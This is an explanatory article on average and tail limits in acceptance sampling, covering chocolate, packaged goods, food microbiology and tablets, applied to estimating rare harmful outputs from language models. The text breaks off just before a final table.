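# Mean and tail limits in sampled testing for harmful outputs

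## What an average limit and an individual limit each control

Inspectors cannot examine every bar in a shipment of chocolate, so they judge the shipment from a few portions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives them two limits, one on the average across the portions and one on any single portion. Regulators of packaging, other foods and medicines set similar pairs of limits because they care about both how much of something bad there is overall and where it is concentrated. An AI system that answers most questions safely but occasionally produces something harmful raises the same two concerns.

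FDA's *CPG Sec 515.700 Chocolate & Chocolate Liquor* (2000) sets out when FDA staff may request a seizure, based on six 100-gram subsamples. The chocolate counts as adulterated if the subsamples average 60 or more insect fragments per 100 grams, or if any one contains 90 or more, even if the average is below 60. For rodent hairs, the average must not exceed 1.0 per 100 grams, and no subsample may contain more than 3.

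The average limit controls only the total number of fragments. Six subsamples averaging 60 fragments contain 360, so under this limit alone a sample with 359 passes, even if they are all in one subsample. The individual limit prevents this by failing any sample with 90 or more fragments in one subsample. But under the individual limit alone, six subsamples of 89 fragments each would pass, a total of 534, which is nearly 50% more than the average limit allows. Under both limits, the most uneven sample that passes has 89 fragments in each of four subsamples, 3 in the fifth and none in the sixth.

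Such a rule has to specify whether a result exactly at the limit passes. FDA's *Food Defect Levels Handbook*, the public list of these levels, gives only the average limit for chocolate, and it sets the rodent level at an average of "1 or more" hairs, while the guide uses "more than 1.0". A sample with six hairs, an average of exactly 1.0 per subsample, and no more than three in any one subsample therefore passes under the guide but fails under the handbook.

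### Total exposure and where it falls

An average limit controls the total people are exposed to, which is the average multiplied by the quantity they consume. Someone who eats 10 kilograms of chocolate over a few years, from a supply averaging 59 fragments per 100 grams, swallows about 5,900 fragments, whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in a few bars.

An average limit controls the total number of fragments per 100 grams, which a manufacturer could lower without removing any fragments. If a lot averaging 100 fragments is mixed with an equal weight of one averaging 10, the blend averages 55, but the public eats as many fragments as before. To prevent this, the FDA handbook forbids blending food at or above the limit with another lot and treats the blend as unlawful whatever its final count.

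The case for an individual limit is clearest in radiation protection. In ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) says to keep the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as is reasonably achievable. It also says to restrict the dose or risk to each individual, to avoid "severely inequitable outcomes". The total dose is the same whether 1,000 workers each receive 1 millisievert or one worker receives 1,000. If every millisievert adds the same small risk of cancer, the expected number of cancers is also the same. The objection to the second arrangement is that one person carries the whole risk.

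Fairness aside, the concentrated arrangement does more harm in total, because high doses damage tissue directly in a way that low doses do not. An individual limit can therefore be justified either because harm should not be concentrated on one person or place or because harm grows faster than the dose. FDA's chocolate guide gives no reason for its limit of 90. According to the handbook, the filth these levels cover poses no inherent hazard to health, so the rule illustrates the arithmetic of paired limits well but is a poor guide to how much real harm to tolerate.

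### Limits on the sample and limits on the lot

The terms used here come from acceptance sampling, the branch of quality control in which an inspector accepts or rejects a batch of goods based on a sample. A *unit* is a single item the inspector measures, here a 100-gram subsample. The *lot* is the whole population that the inspector uses the sample to judge. A *mean limit* is the highest average level of contamination or harm allowed across the lot. Inspectors check it using the sample average, which will be somewhat above or below the true average. A *unit limit* is a level that no single unit in the sample may reach, such as FDA's 90 fragments.

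A unit limit applies to each unit tested, though it is easy to mistake for a statement about the whole lot. A *tail limit* sets the largest share of units in the whole lot that may exceed a stated level. For example, "No subsample we open may hold 90 fragments" is a unit limit, while "At most 1% of all the 100-gram portions in this shipment may hold more than 89" is a tail limit.

A unit limit sets no definite standard for a lot unless the sample size is specified. If exactly 1% of the portions in a shipment of chocolate hold 90 fragments or more, six random subsamples will all fall under a unit limit of 90 about 94% of the time. Sixty will do so 55% of the time, and 300 only 5% of the time. The shipment and the limit are the same in each case, but the shipment goes from nearly always passing to nearly always failing. A tail limit does set a definite standard, and a larger sample only makes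 the check on it more accurate.

The gap matters most when a sample contains no failing items. *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling*, from the international food-standards body Codex Alimentarius, calculates what an inspector may conclude from such a sample. Sixty clean items drawn at random support the claim, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the lot fails. Lowering that figure to 2% takes 150 clean items, and lowering it to 1% takes 300. By the same calculation, six clean subsamples support only the claim that no more than 39% of the lot is over the limit.

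Codex Alimentarius also criticizes the common shortcut of testing one item and comparing it with the maximum. If 20% of the lot is over the maximum, a single item misses the problem 80% of the time. The comparison also confuses two quantities, because the single result serves as an estimate of the lot's average, while the maximum is a limit on the whole spread of values. An earlier text, Codex Alimentarius' *Proposed Draft General Guidelines on Sampling*, asks the people who write a standard to state, before anyone designs a test, whether a specified high proportion of items has to comply or whether the average does. If it is the average, they should also state whether to add a tolerance. The draft states that no sampling plan can guarantee that every item in a lot conforms.

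### The two ways a test can be wrong

A sample can be better or worse than the lot it came from, so a test needs two error rates. The *producer's risk* is the probability that a lot at a specified good quality level fails, and the *consumer's risk* is the probability that one at a specified bad quality level passes.

The simplest plan to see them in is pass/fail. The inspector draws *n* units, labels each one as passing or failing, and accepts the lot if the failures number no more than *c*, the *acceptance number*. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, works through a plan with 52 units and an acceptance number of 3. If a share *p* of a very large lot fails, the probability of acceptance is

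$$P_a = \sum_{d=0}^{3} \binom{52}{d}\, p^d (1-p)^{52-d}$$

Each term is the chance of drawing exactly *d* failing units. At *p* = 3%, the chances of drawing none, one, two and three are about 0.205, 0.330, 0.260 and 0.134, which add up to 0.93. Repeating the sum for other values of *p* gives the *operating characteristic curve*, the probability of passing plotted against the true quality of the lot. Some points on it:

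| True share of the lot that fails | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the lot passes | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.739 | 0.502 | 0.223 | 0.115 |

Both risks can be read from this curve once someone has defined which failure rates are good and which are bad. If a 2% failure rate counts as good, the producer's risk is 2.0%. If 12% counts as bad, the consumer's risk is 11.5%; if 10% already counts as bad, the same plan has a consumer's risk of 22.3%. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives a typical range of 1% to 20% for either risk, and Codex describes 5% for the producer and 10% for the consumer as the usual choices.

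Consumer's risk is the chance that a bad lot passes. The share of accepted lots that are bad is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many bad lots arrive. If a supplier sends only bad lots, every accepted lot will be bad, however low the consumer's risk.

A perfect test would have a curve that drops straight from 1 to 0 at the dividing line. Sampling gives a slope instead, and a steeper slope requires testing more units. In one Codex Alimentarius example, a buyer of milk powder wants to reject lots with 20% discoloured product. If the seller only asks that lots with 5% be reliably accepted, 38 samples are enough. The number rises to 109 at 10% and 500 at 15%.

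The chocolate rule's limit on individual units is itself a pass/fail plan, with six units and an acceptance number of zero. Adding the limit on the average changes the curve, and calculating by how much requires a model of how fragments spread through the chocolate.

### Queries and outputs

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) distinguish this variation in outputs to a single query from variation in the queries people send. They point out that most safety evaluations examine the variation in queries closely but take only one or a few outputs per query.

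For a given query, the *query harm probability* is the probability that one output sampled for it is harmful. "Harmful" here means that a *judge*, the person or model that labels outputs, says so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the same quantity under the name "elicitation probability", for any behaviour a tester might be looking for. Write it as *q*. If each output is a fresh draw, the chance of at least one harmful output in *k* tries is

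$$1-(1-q)^k$$

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses this *k*-sample risk to criticise tests that check only the model's greedy output, which it produces by choosing the most likely next word every time. A query whose greedy output is safe scores zero on such a test, no matter how large *q* is.

These small probabilities are common in practice. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy output was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled outputs per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. Some of that increase could come from false alarms by the judge, since even a very rare false alarm is likely to occur somewhere in 10,000 outputs. But the same judge found a harmful output for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain a minor part of the 74.0%, unless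 they are far more common on Llama's outputs than on Olmo's.

The *mean harm rate* is the average query harm probability over the queries a system receives, weighted by how often each is asked. It corresponds to the average fragment count and, like any average, does not show which queries produce the harm.

In System A, every query has a harm probability of 1 in 100,000. In System B, one query in 1,000 has a harm probability of 1%, and the rest have none. B's mean harm rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, the same as A's.

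| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harmful outputs per day, at 10 million queries | 100 | 100 |
| Highest query harm probability | 0.001% | 1% |
| Chance of harm when someone asks the worst query 100 times | 0.1% | 63% |

A mean limit treats A and B alike, which is right if only the daily total matters. But the two differ when people repeat a query. Someone who finds one of B's bad queries and asks it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful output. A has no such queries, so reaching 63% would take 100,000 attempts. The repetition can also come from 100 people with the same worry about the same medicine, each independently asking the same query.

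(The 63% is no coincidence. Anything with a 1-in-*k* chance, tried *k* times, happens at least once with a probability of about 63%, provided *k* is fairly large. Angell and colleagues imagine a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query and a million queries a day. That does average one harmful output a day, but the approximation in their footnote would make at least one a day a certainty, when the true figure is again 63%.)

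B is worse than A when a user keeps trying. But B may well be easier to repair, because a developer who could recognise the bad queries could bring the mean harm rate to zero by blocking 0.1% of traffic. No comparable fix would work on A. Real models are neither A nor B, but Jones and colleagues report that much of the risk in deployment frequently comes from the queries with the largest probabilities of producing harmful output, which is B's pattern. They also note that low probabilities spread over many queries can still add up.

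A tester who wants a limit that distinguishes System A from System B has to choose the unit carefully. If the unit is an output, its level of harm is either 0 or 1, so the share of harmful outputs is the mean harm rate and a tail limit only repeats the mean limit. If the unit is a query, its level is its harm probability, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a tail limit adds a separate constraint. Suppose at most one query in 10,000 may have a harm probability above 0.1%. System A passes because none of its queries exceeds that threshold, and System B fails because one in 1,000 does. Jones and colleagues call the share of queries above such a threshold the "behavior frequency". They call the highest probability among a given number of sampled queries the "worst-query risk". A unit limit on queries would restrict this risk, which rises with the number sampled, just as the worst chocolate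 subsample does.

An inspector can count the fragments in a subsample of chocolate, but a tester can't determine a query's harm probability from a single output. If testers draw queries at random from the traffic and take one output for each, every output has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being harmful, whether it came from A or B. The number of harmful outputs then has the same distribution for both systems, so counting them can't distinguish A from B, however large the test.

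A test of the usual size would probably find no harm in either system. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. A test of 1,000 random queries with one output each has a 99% chance of finding no harm in either system. For B, there is a 37% chance that the 1,000 include none of the bad queries, and in that case repeating the same 1,000 any number of times would still produce no harmful output.

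## Rules that combine the two limits in packaging, food and medicines

The chocolate rule has one test for the average and one for each portion, and each lot must pass both. Inspectors of packaged goods work the same way, but they add a third test and state the error rates. Food microbiologists sort portions into bands by contamination level and limit the number in the worse bands. Drug manufacturers combine the average and the spread of their tablets into a single score.

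### Packaged goods: separate tests

A bag labelled 500 grams rarely holds exactly 500 grams. OIML's *Quantity of product in prepackages* (2016), or R 87 for short, sets out how far packages may fall short of their labels. OIML is the International Organization of Legal Metrology, an intergovernmental body that writes model regulations for weights and measures. R 87 has three requirements for a lot:

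1. The packages hold, on average, at least the quantity on the label.
2. At most 2.5% of them are short by more than the *tolerable deficiency*, T, but not by more than 2T.
3. None is short by more than 2T.

T depends on the labelled quantity. It is 9% of that quantity for packages up to 50 grams, 3% from 300 to 500 grams and 1.5% from 1 to 10 kilograms. For a 500-gram bag, T is 15 grams, so at most 2.5% of the bags may hold between 470 and 485 grams, and none may hold less than 470 grams.

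The first requirement is a mean limit, set as a minimum because the fault here is having too little. The second is a tail limit. The third also covers the whole lot, but an inspector who opens only a sample has to apply it as a unit limit, failing the lot if any sampled package is short by more than 2T.

The size of the sample depends on the size of the lot, which at a production line is the line's maximum hourly output. Some rows of the plan:

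| Packages in the lot | Packages to sample | Number allowed between T and 2T short | Correction factor for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 81 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 600 to 100,000 | 98 | 5 | 0.24 to 0.27 |

The correction factor is there because samples vary. If a lot averages exactly 500 grams, about half of all samples from it will average less than 500, so a test without any allowance would fail half the lots that just comply. R 87 therefore fails a lot only if

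$$\bar q < Q - \text{SCF}\times s$$

where $\bar q$ is the sample average, *Q* the label quantity, *s* the standard deviation of the sample (the usual measure of how widely values scatter around their average) and SCF the correction factor. For a sample of *n* packages from a lot of *N*,

$$\text{SCF}=\frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The value of *t* comes from Student's t distribution, which statisticians use when they estimate the spread from the sample. It is chosen so that a lot that exactly meets the label has a 0.5% chance of failing. For a sample of 98 packages from a lot of 10,000, *t* is 2.63 and the factor is 0.26.

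Suppose an inspector weighs the contents of 98 bags from an hour's output of 10,000. They average 498.5 grams, with a standard deviation of 7 grams. Three hold less than 485 grams, which is within the five allowed, and none holds less than 470 grams, so the lot passes both the count and the 2T test. The average is 1.5 grams short of the label, which is within the allowance of 0.26 × 7, or 1.8 grams, so the lot also passes the test on the average. With an average of 498.0 grams it would have failed.

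R 87 states the risks that its sampling plan has to meet:

| Test | Good lot | Must pass at least | Bad lot | Must fail at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Averages the label quantity or more | 99.5% of the time | Averages more than 0.74 standard deviations below the label | 90% of the time |
| Individual packages | 2.5% are short by more than T | 95% of the time | 9% are short by more than T | 90% of the time |

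The producer's risk is 0.5% for the average and 5% for individual packages, and the consumer's risk is 10% for both. For bags with a standard deviation of 7 grams, the bad lot in the first row averages less than 494.8 grams. With a sample of 98, the test does much better than that row requires, failing 90% of lots that average only about 2.8 grams under the label.

The test of individual packages only narrowly meets its targets. In a very large lot where 2.5% of packages are short by more than T, the chance of finding five or fewer in the sample is 96.3%. For a lot where 9% are short by more than T, OIML assumes that the contents follow a bell curve centred on the label quantity, which puts 0.37% of packages beyond 2T. This lot fails 90.4% of the time. Without the 2T rule it would fail only 88.5% of the time and miss the target, so even these rare packages affect the result.

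The sample sizes and acceptance numbers in the 2004 edition did not guarantee the 90%, as OIML acknowledges in an annex. Two outside reviewers, Sim and Willink, found the error, and Willink also pointed out that the calculation ignored the 2T rule.

The requirements also limit the spread, though none of them mentions it. If the bags average exactly 500 grams and follow a bell curve, keeping 97.5% of them above 485 grams requires a standard deviation of no more than 15 / 1.96, or 7.65 grams. A packer whose machine has a standard deviation of 10 grams has to aim for about 504.6 grams, so an imprecise machine costs 4.6 grams of product per bag. (Even with a standard deviation of 7.65 grams, a bell curve puts about 4 bags in 100,000 below 470 grams. OIML rounds this to zero.)

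Opening 98 packages is expensive when the inspector has to destroy them, so R 87 includes an optional stepwise plan. For lots of 1,000 or more, the inspector starts with 40 packages and accepts the individual test if none is short by more than T. If one is, the sample grows to 55, and it can keep growing in steps to 135 packages, of which six may be short by more than T. Any package short by more than 2T still fails the lot at once. Vaterlaus and Li presented an earlier version of this plan in *Control of quantity of prepackages* (2015) as a way to save time for inspectors and packers. The plan saves the most time on good lots. If 1% of packages are short by more than T, the lot passes the individual test on the first 40 packages about two-thirds of the time. However, stopping at 40 weakens the check on the average. The correction factor rises to 0.43, so bags with a standard deviation of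 7 grams can average 3 grams under the label and pass.

The 2016 edition is still current. In 2026 OIML lists it among its committee's publications, and the committee's only open project is a template to go with it. The edition is a model for national laws, which can set different numbers. Vaterlaus and Li mention countries that allow 2% of packages, instead of 2.5%, to be short by between T and 2T.

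### Bacteria in food: counts in bands

The contents of filled bags cluster around their average, but bacterial counts can vary widely between portions of the same food, so microbiologists usually work with the logarithm of the count. Dahms (2004), in *Microbiological sampling plans*, uses examples in which the base-10 logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. In such a lot, the counts in the middle 95% of portions span a factor of more than 1,000, and the most contaminated 3% of portions hold about half of all the bacteria. The average of five portions therefore depends mostly on whether one of them is heavily contaminated.

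A *three-class plan* avoids averaging. It has four numbers:

- *n* is the number of portions to test.
- *m* is the highest count that is satisfactory.
- *M* is the highest count that is tolerable at all. Portions between *m* and *M* are marginal.
- *c* is the largest number of marginal portions at which the lot still passes.

The lot fails if any portion exceeds *M* or if more than *c* are marginal, so the acceptance number is zero for unacceptable portions and *c* for marginal ones. *Considering the Design of Three-Class Sampling Plans for Process Control* (Powell and LaBudde, 2014) defines a count exactly at *m* as satisfactory and one exactly at *M* as marginal.

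Under a plan with *n* = 5, *c* = 2, *m* = 100 and *M* = 1,000 colony-forming units per gram (cfu/g, roughly the number of live bacteria per gram), five portions with counts of 40, 70, 90, 250 and 800 pass, because only two are marginal (between 100 and 1,000) and none is over 1,000. Five with counts of 10, 10, 110, 110 and 110 fail because three are marginal, even though their average is only 70, compared with 250 for the sample that passes. The plan has no mean limit, but a passing sample can average at most 460, which happens when three portions are at 100 and two are at 1,000.

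To find the probability that a lot passes, let *p*₁ be the share of its portions that are satisfactory and *p*₂ the share that are marginal. Each portion drawn falls into one of three classes, so the calculation is a trinomial version of the pass/fail sum:

$$P_a=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}\,p_2^{\,i}\,p_1^{\,n-i}$$

Each term is the chance of drawing exactly *i* marginal portions and no unacceptable ones. The unacceptable share is 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂, so a larger share lowers the result even though it does not appear in the formula.

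The shares themselves have to come from somewhere. ICMSF (2021), the International Commission on Microbiological Specifications for Foods, whose work established these plans in the food trade, calculates them from a bell curve for the logarithms:

$$p_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log m-\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad p_1+p_2=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log M-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here *μ* is the average logarithm in the lot, *σ* is the standard deviation and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve lying below *z* standard deviations above its centre. If *μ* is 1.2 and *σ* is 0.8, then *p*₁ is Φ(1), or 84.1%, and *p*₁ + *p*₂ is Φ(2.25), or 98.8%. So 14.6% of portions are marginal and 1.2% unacceptable. The three terms are

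$$p_1^5+5\,p_2\,p_1^4+10\,p_2^2\,p_1^3 = 0.4216+0.3669+0.1277\approx 0.916$$

The lot fails 8.4% of the time. In 6.0% of cases at least one portion is over *M*, and in the other 2.4% three or more are marginal. The same calculation for more and less contaminated lots gives:

| Geometric mean, cfu/g | 2.5 | 16 | 40 | 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, cfu/g | 14 | 86 | 217 | 865 |
| Marginal portions | 2.2% | 14.6% | 26.8% | 44.0% |
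| Unacceptable portions | 0.06% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 15.9% |
| Probability that the lot passes | 0.997 | 0.916 | 0.703 | 0.193 |

The first row is the average on the logarithmic scale, converted back to a count, which is the "mean" Dahms uses. Someone who eats the food regularly is exposed to the ordinary average, which is about 5.5 times higher at this spread. A mean limit for anything this uneven has to specify which average it refers to.

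These probabilities depend heavily on the assumed spread. If *σ* is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the lot with a geometric mean of 16 passes 99.99% of the time instead of 91.6%. An inspector can apply a three-class plan without assuming anything about the distribution, but must assume something about it to draw conclusions about the lot's average from the results.

How strict a plan is when it allows some marginal portions depends on where *m* lies. Codex Alimentarius compares two plans with five samples each. One passes a lot if no sample exceeds 10,000. The other also requires that no more than one exceeds 5,000, which makes it stricter. The second plan also separates good lots from bad ones more sharply with the same number of samples, because marginal results are much more common than unacceptable ones and five samples will often contain some.

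Small samples are still a weakness. If 10% of the portions in a lot are above *M*, five samples miss all of them 59% of the time. Codex Alimentarius therefore considers five-sample plans suitable only when the limits are well below the level at which food becomes unsafe. Dahms illustrates the problem with a pass/fail plan for *Listeria* in smoked salmon that tests ten samples and allows none to exceed 100 cfu/g. If 100 cfu/g is also the safety objective, about 26% of a lot's units must exceed it before the plan rejects the lot 95% of the time.

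Sampling plans for the most dangerous organisms have no marginal band. Hong Kong's Centre for Food Safety prefers a pass/fail plan when the organism is not permitted in a food sample, and a three-class plan when some number is allowed (*Guidance Notes on Sampling Plan for Microbiological Analysis*). The Codex criterion for *Salmonella* in powdered infant formula uses 60 samples of 25 grams, all of which must be free of the organism. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.8 again, that plan has a 95% chance of detecting *Salmonella* at a mean concentration of one organism per 526 grams.

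A regulator with a model of how contamination causes illness can choose the limits by their effect on consumers' risk of illness. *Guidance on the requirements for the development of microbiological criteria*, from the European Food Safety Authority, does this for *Campylobacter* on Danish chicken, using pass/fail plans that test five samples per batch and allow one to exceed the limit. A limit of 1,000 cfu/g fails about 10% of batches and reduces the risk to about 30% of its current level, while a limit of 100 cfu/g fails about 20% and reduces the risk to 5%. Both reductions assume that producers test every batch and either treat the failed ones or keep them off the fresh-meat market. The effects would be quite different in countries with more or less contaminated chicken.

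Three-class plans are a general method with no single edition to check. Codex Alimentarius describes them in its current guidance on sampling, and the Singapore Food Agency's *Annex B. Parameters of Sampling Plan Used to Set Microbiological Standards* sets out the version the agency has adopted for testing finished products.

### Tablets and capsules: one score

Sorting counts into bands discards information, because 101 and 999 are both classed as marginal. Dahms describes an alternative, the *variables plan*, which uses the measurements themselves. The inspector averages the logarithms of the counts, adds *k* times their standard deviation and rejects the lot if the total exceeds a limit. A lot can fail because its average is too high, its portions vary too much or a combination of the two.

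The standard test for the dose in tablets has much the same form. It appears in USP's *Uniformity of Dosage Units* (2023), chapter 905 of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines. A laboratory measures the drug in each of 10 tablets as a percentage of the dose on the label and calculates an *acceptance value*:

$$AV = |R-\bar X| + ks$$

$\bar X$ is the tablets' average drug content and *s* is its standard deviation. *R* is a reference value (USP calls it M, but it is unrelated to the microbiologists' *M*). If the average is between 98.5% and 101.5% of the label dose, *R* equals the average and the first term is zero. If the average is lower, *R* is 98.5%, and if it is higher, *R* is 101.5%. Manufacturers with an approved target above 101.5% use that target as the upper end of the range.

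The test has two stages:

1. With 10 tablets, *k* is 2.4. The batch passes if the acceptance value is 15 or less.
2. Otherwise the laboratory tests 20 more and recalculates with all 30, using a *k* of 2.0. The batch passes if the acceptance value is now 15 or less and every tablet is within 25% of *R*.

USP's *FAQs* include a batch that narrowly fails. Its first 10 tablets average 98.98% with a standard deviation of 6.50. The average is within the range that carries no penalty, so the acceptance value is 2.4 × 6.50, or 15.60, which is too high. All 30 tablets average 98.31% with a standard deviation of 7.38. *R* is now 98.5, and the acceptance value is 0.19 + 2.0 × 7.38, or about 14.9, which is low enough. But the batch fails because one of the 30 tablets contains 73.80%, and no tablet may contain less than 75% of *R*, which is 73.875%.

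The first stage has no limit on individual tablets and does not need one, because a single bad tablet among 10 raises the standard deviation so much that the acceptance value rules out anything below about 80.7% or above about 119.3%. The second stage needs the separate limit because one outlier among 30 tablets has less effect on the standard deviation, and *k* is also smaller. If 29 tablets contained 99.9% of the dose and the last contained only 59%, the acceptance value would still be just under 15.

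The acceptance value lets a manufacturer trade accuracy against consistency. With 30 tablets, the largest standard deviation that passes falls as the average moves away from the label dose:

| Average content | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation that passes | 7.5 | 5.75 | 3.25 | 0.75 |

When the average is below 98.5%, an acceptance value of 15 or less is equivalent to $\bar X - ks \ge 83.5$. If the tablets follow a bell curve with the sample's average and standard deviation, a *k* of 2.0 means that at most about 2.3% of the batch contains less than 83.5% of the dose. The acceptance value therefore works as an approximate tail limit, with the tail estimated from the sample's average and spread even if no sampled tablet falls below 83.5%.

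The test is a poor mean limit, however, because a batch of identical tablets, each with 84% of the dose, would pass. Another test, the assay, prevents this. It measures the drug in a blend of several tablets and, as USP explains, typically requires 90% to 110% of the label dose. So even a test that combines the average and the spread in one number relies on a separate mean limit.

Before USP harmonized the chapter with the European and Japanese pharmacopoeias, its test was close to a three-class plan. It limited the number of tablets outside 85% to 115% of the label dose, allowed none outside 75% to 125%, and limited the standard deviation relative to the average. The current test dropped the inner band and kept a version of the outer one. According to USP, it is at least as conservative as the old test.

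The current text took effect on 1 August 2023. The three pharmacopoeias had agreed on the changes in November 2015, but USP accidentally left them out of its book, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Harmonized Standard* (2022). USP's *General Methods* (2026) lists the same revision as the latest as of 30 January 2026.

### Choosing between the designs

The biggest practical difference is whether good performance on one measure can make up for bad performance on another, which R 87 doesn't allow. If every 500-gram bag holds between 499 and 499.8 grams, the lot fails because the allowance for the average is tiny when the weights vary so little. No customer would notice the missing gram, but a packer who fills 10,000 bags an hour and leaves half a gram out of each keeps 5 kilograms of product each hour that customers have paid for. The same shortfall in tablets, about 0.1%, carries no penalty.

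Separate tests are useful when two different complaints are possible. In packaging, one is that customers as a group paid for goods they didn't get, which depends only on the average. The other is that a particular customer got a badly underfilled bag, which generous filling of other customers' bags doesn't make up for. Separate tests also show the packer which fault to correct. The disadvantage is that someone has to calculate the tests' error rates jointly, and the 2004 edition of R 87 lacked that calculation.

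Bands work well when harm rises steeply with the level, particularly when a few units can be hundreds of times worse than the rest. They are also useful when the lower limit, *m*, marks a loss of control rather than actual harm. A few portions over *m* may hurt nobody, but they suggest a problem in the factory, and they turn up in small samples long before a dangerous portion does. The worked sample showed the weakness of bands, because three portions just over the line counted for more than one portion eight times over it. A three-class plan therefore also needs a mean limit if total exposure is itself a concern.

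A single score suits measurements that cluster around a target, where being too far off in either direction does harm. Too much of a drug can be as bad for a patient as too little, and a patient who takes a tablet every day is affected by both the average dose and how much it varies. The score also gets more information from a small sample than counting does. Ten tablets can be enough to pass a batch, while R 87 needs at least 40 packages from a large lot because its test of individual packages only counts how many are short. But this advantage depends on the measurements following a bell curve. The measured tablets are evidence about the unmeasured ones only if the rare bad tablet comes from the same distribution as the ordinary variation, rather than from, say, an occasional jam in the machine.

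The harm probabilities of queries may look nothing like a bell curve. In System B, they are zero for all but one query in 1,000. Suppose a tester could measure these probabilities exactly for 30 random queries, and scored each system by its average plus two standard deviations. System A, whose queries are all alike, would always score 0.001%. In 97% of tests, the 30 queries would include none of System B's dangerous ones, so System B would score zero, which is better than System A. Counting the queries with a harm probability above 0.1% would usually miss the dangerous ones too, but the two systems would then tie at zero. The tester could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that no more than 9.5% of queries are above that level.

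## Calculating what a combined rule passes and fails

Suppose a chocolate lot has a true average of 50 insect fragments per 100 grams, below the average limit of 60. An inspector draws six 100-gram subsamples at random. The lot fails the average limit if they hold 360 fragments or more in total, and the unit limit if any one of them holds 90 or more. How often each failure happens depends on how the fragments are distributed in the chocolate. FDA's guide contains no data on that distribution, so the calculation must assume one.

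### Scattered and clumped fragments

The simplest assumption is that each fragment's location is independent of the others. The counts then follow a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance equals its average, so a subsample's standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. A count of 90 is more than five standard deviations above the average. The total for six subsamples averages 300 with a standard deviation of 17.3, so 360 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. This lot fails the average limit in 0.04% of inspections and the unit limit in about one in 730,000.

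But an infested sack of cocoa beans could leave one part of a lot much dirtier than the rest. The usual model for this is the *negative binomial distribution*, which gives each subsample its own underlying average and then scatters the count around it. For a lot with average *μ*, the probability of a count of *x* is

$$P(X=x)=\binom{x+k-1}{x}\left(\frac{k}{k+\mu}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{\mu}{k+\mu}\right)^{x}$$

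and the variance is *μ* + *μ*²/*k*. The number *k* is the *dispersion*, and the smaller it is, the more the fragments clump.

With a dispersion of 5, the variance is 50 + 2,500/5 = 550 and the standard deviation 23.5. Adding up the formula from 90 upwards gives 0.0634, so about one portion in 16 is at or over the unit limit. The chance that a sample of six includes at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0634)^6\approx 0.325$$

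The total of the six counts is also negative binomial, with an average of 300 and a dispersion of 30, and it reaches 360 with a probability of 0.150. The same steps for other degrees of clumping give:

| Fragments | Standard deviation of one subsample | Fails the average limit | Fails the unit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (Poisson) | 7.1 | 0.04% | 0.0001% |
| Slightly clumped (*k* = 20) | 13.2 | 3.8% | 3.0% |
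| Clumped (*k* = 5) | 23.5 | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| Heavily clumped (*k* = 2) | 36.1 | 23.3% | 56.9% |

All four lots average 50 fragments, so the unit limit mainly restricts unevenness. It is a poor guide to the average. A lot with independent fragments that averages 60, exactly at the average limit, fails the unit limit only 0.1% of the time, while a heavily clumped lot that averages 30 fails it 11% of the time.

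Clumped lots also fail the average limit more often, but for a different reason. Clumping makes the average of six subsamples a less reliable estimate of the lot's average, so more lots that comply fail by chance. More sampling reduces this producer's risk. With 60 subsamples instead of six, the lot with a dispersion of 5 would fail the average limit less than 0.1% of the time. It would still fail the unit limit 98% of the time, because one portion in 16 actually holds 90 fragments or more.

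### The chance of failing either limit

The results under the two limits are not independent, because both limits use the same six counts. A subsample with 110 fragments fails the unit limit and also supplies almost a third of the 360 needed to fail the average limit. Multiplying the two pass probabilities therefore gives the wrong chance of passing both. For the lot with a dispersion of 5, it gives 0.850 × 0.675, or 57%, and so a 43% chance of failing.

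The easiest way to get the right answer is to simulate the inspection many times and count. In Python:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
x = rng.negative_binomial(5, 5/55, size=(1_000_000, 6))
avg = x.sum(axis=1) >= 360
unit = x.max(axis=1) >= 90
print((avg & ~unit).mean(), (unit & ~avg).mean(), (avg & unit).mean())
```

Each of the million rows is one inspection of the same lot. The second argument, 5/55, is *k*/(*k* + *μ*). The printed proportions should come within about 0.1 percentage points of these:

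| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fails the average limit only | 2.6% |
| Fails the unit limit only | 20.1% |
| Fails both | 12.4% |
| Passes | 64.9% |

The lot fails 35% of the time, rather than the 43% given by multiplying the separate probabilities of passing each limit, because the two results are related. Of the samples with a subsample of 90 or more, 38% also fail the average limit, compared with 4% of the others. Multiplication works if the second probability takes account of the first result. The probability that all six subsamples are under 90 is 0.675, and when they are, the probability that they average less than 60 is 0.961. The probability of passing both limits is therefore 0.675 × 0.961 = 0.649.

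Repeating the calculation for other true averages gives the operating characteristic curve of the whole rule, here as failure probabilities:

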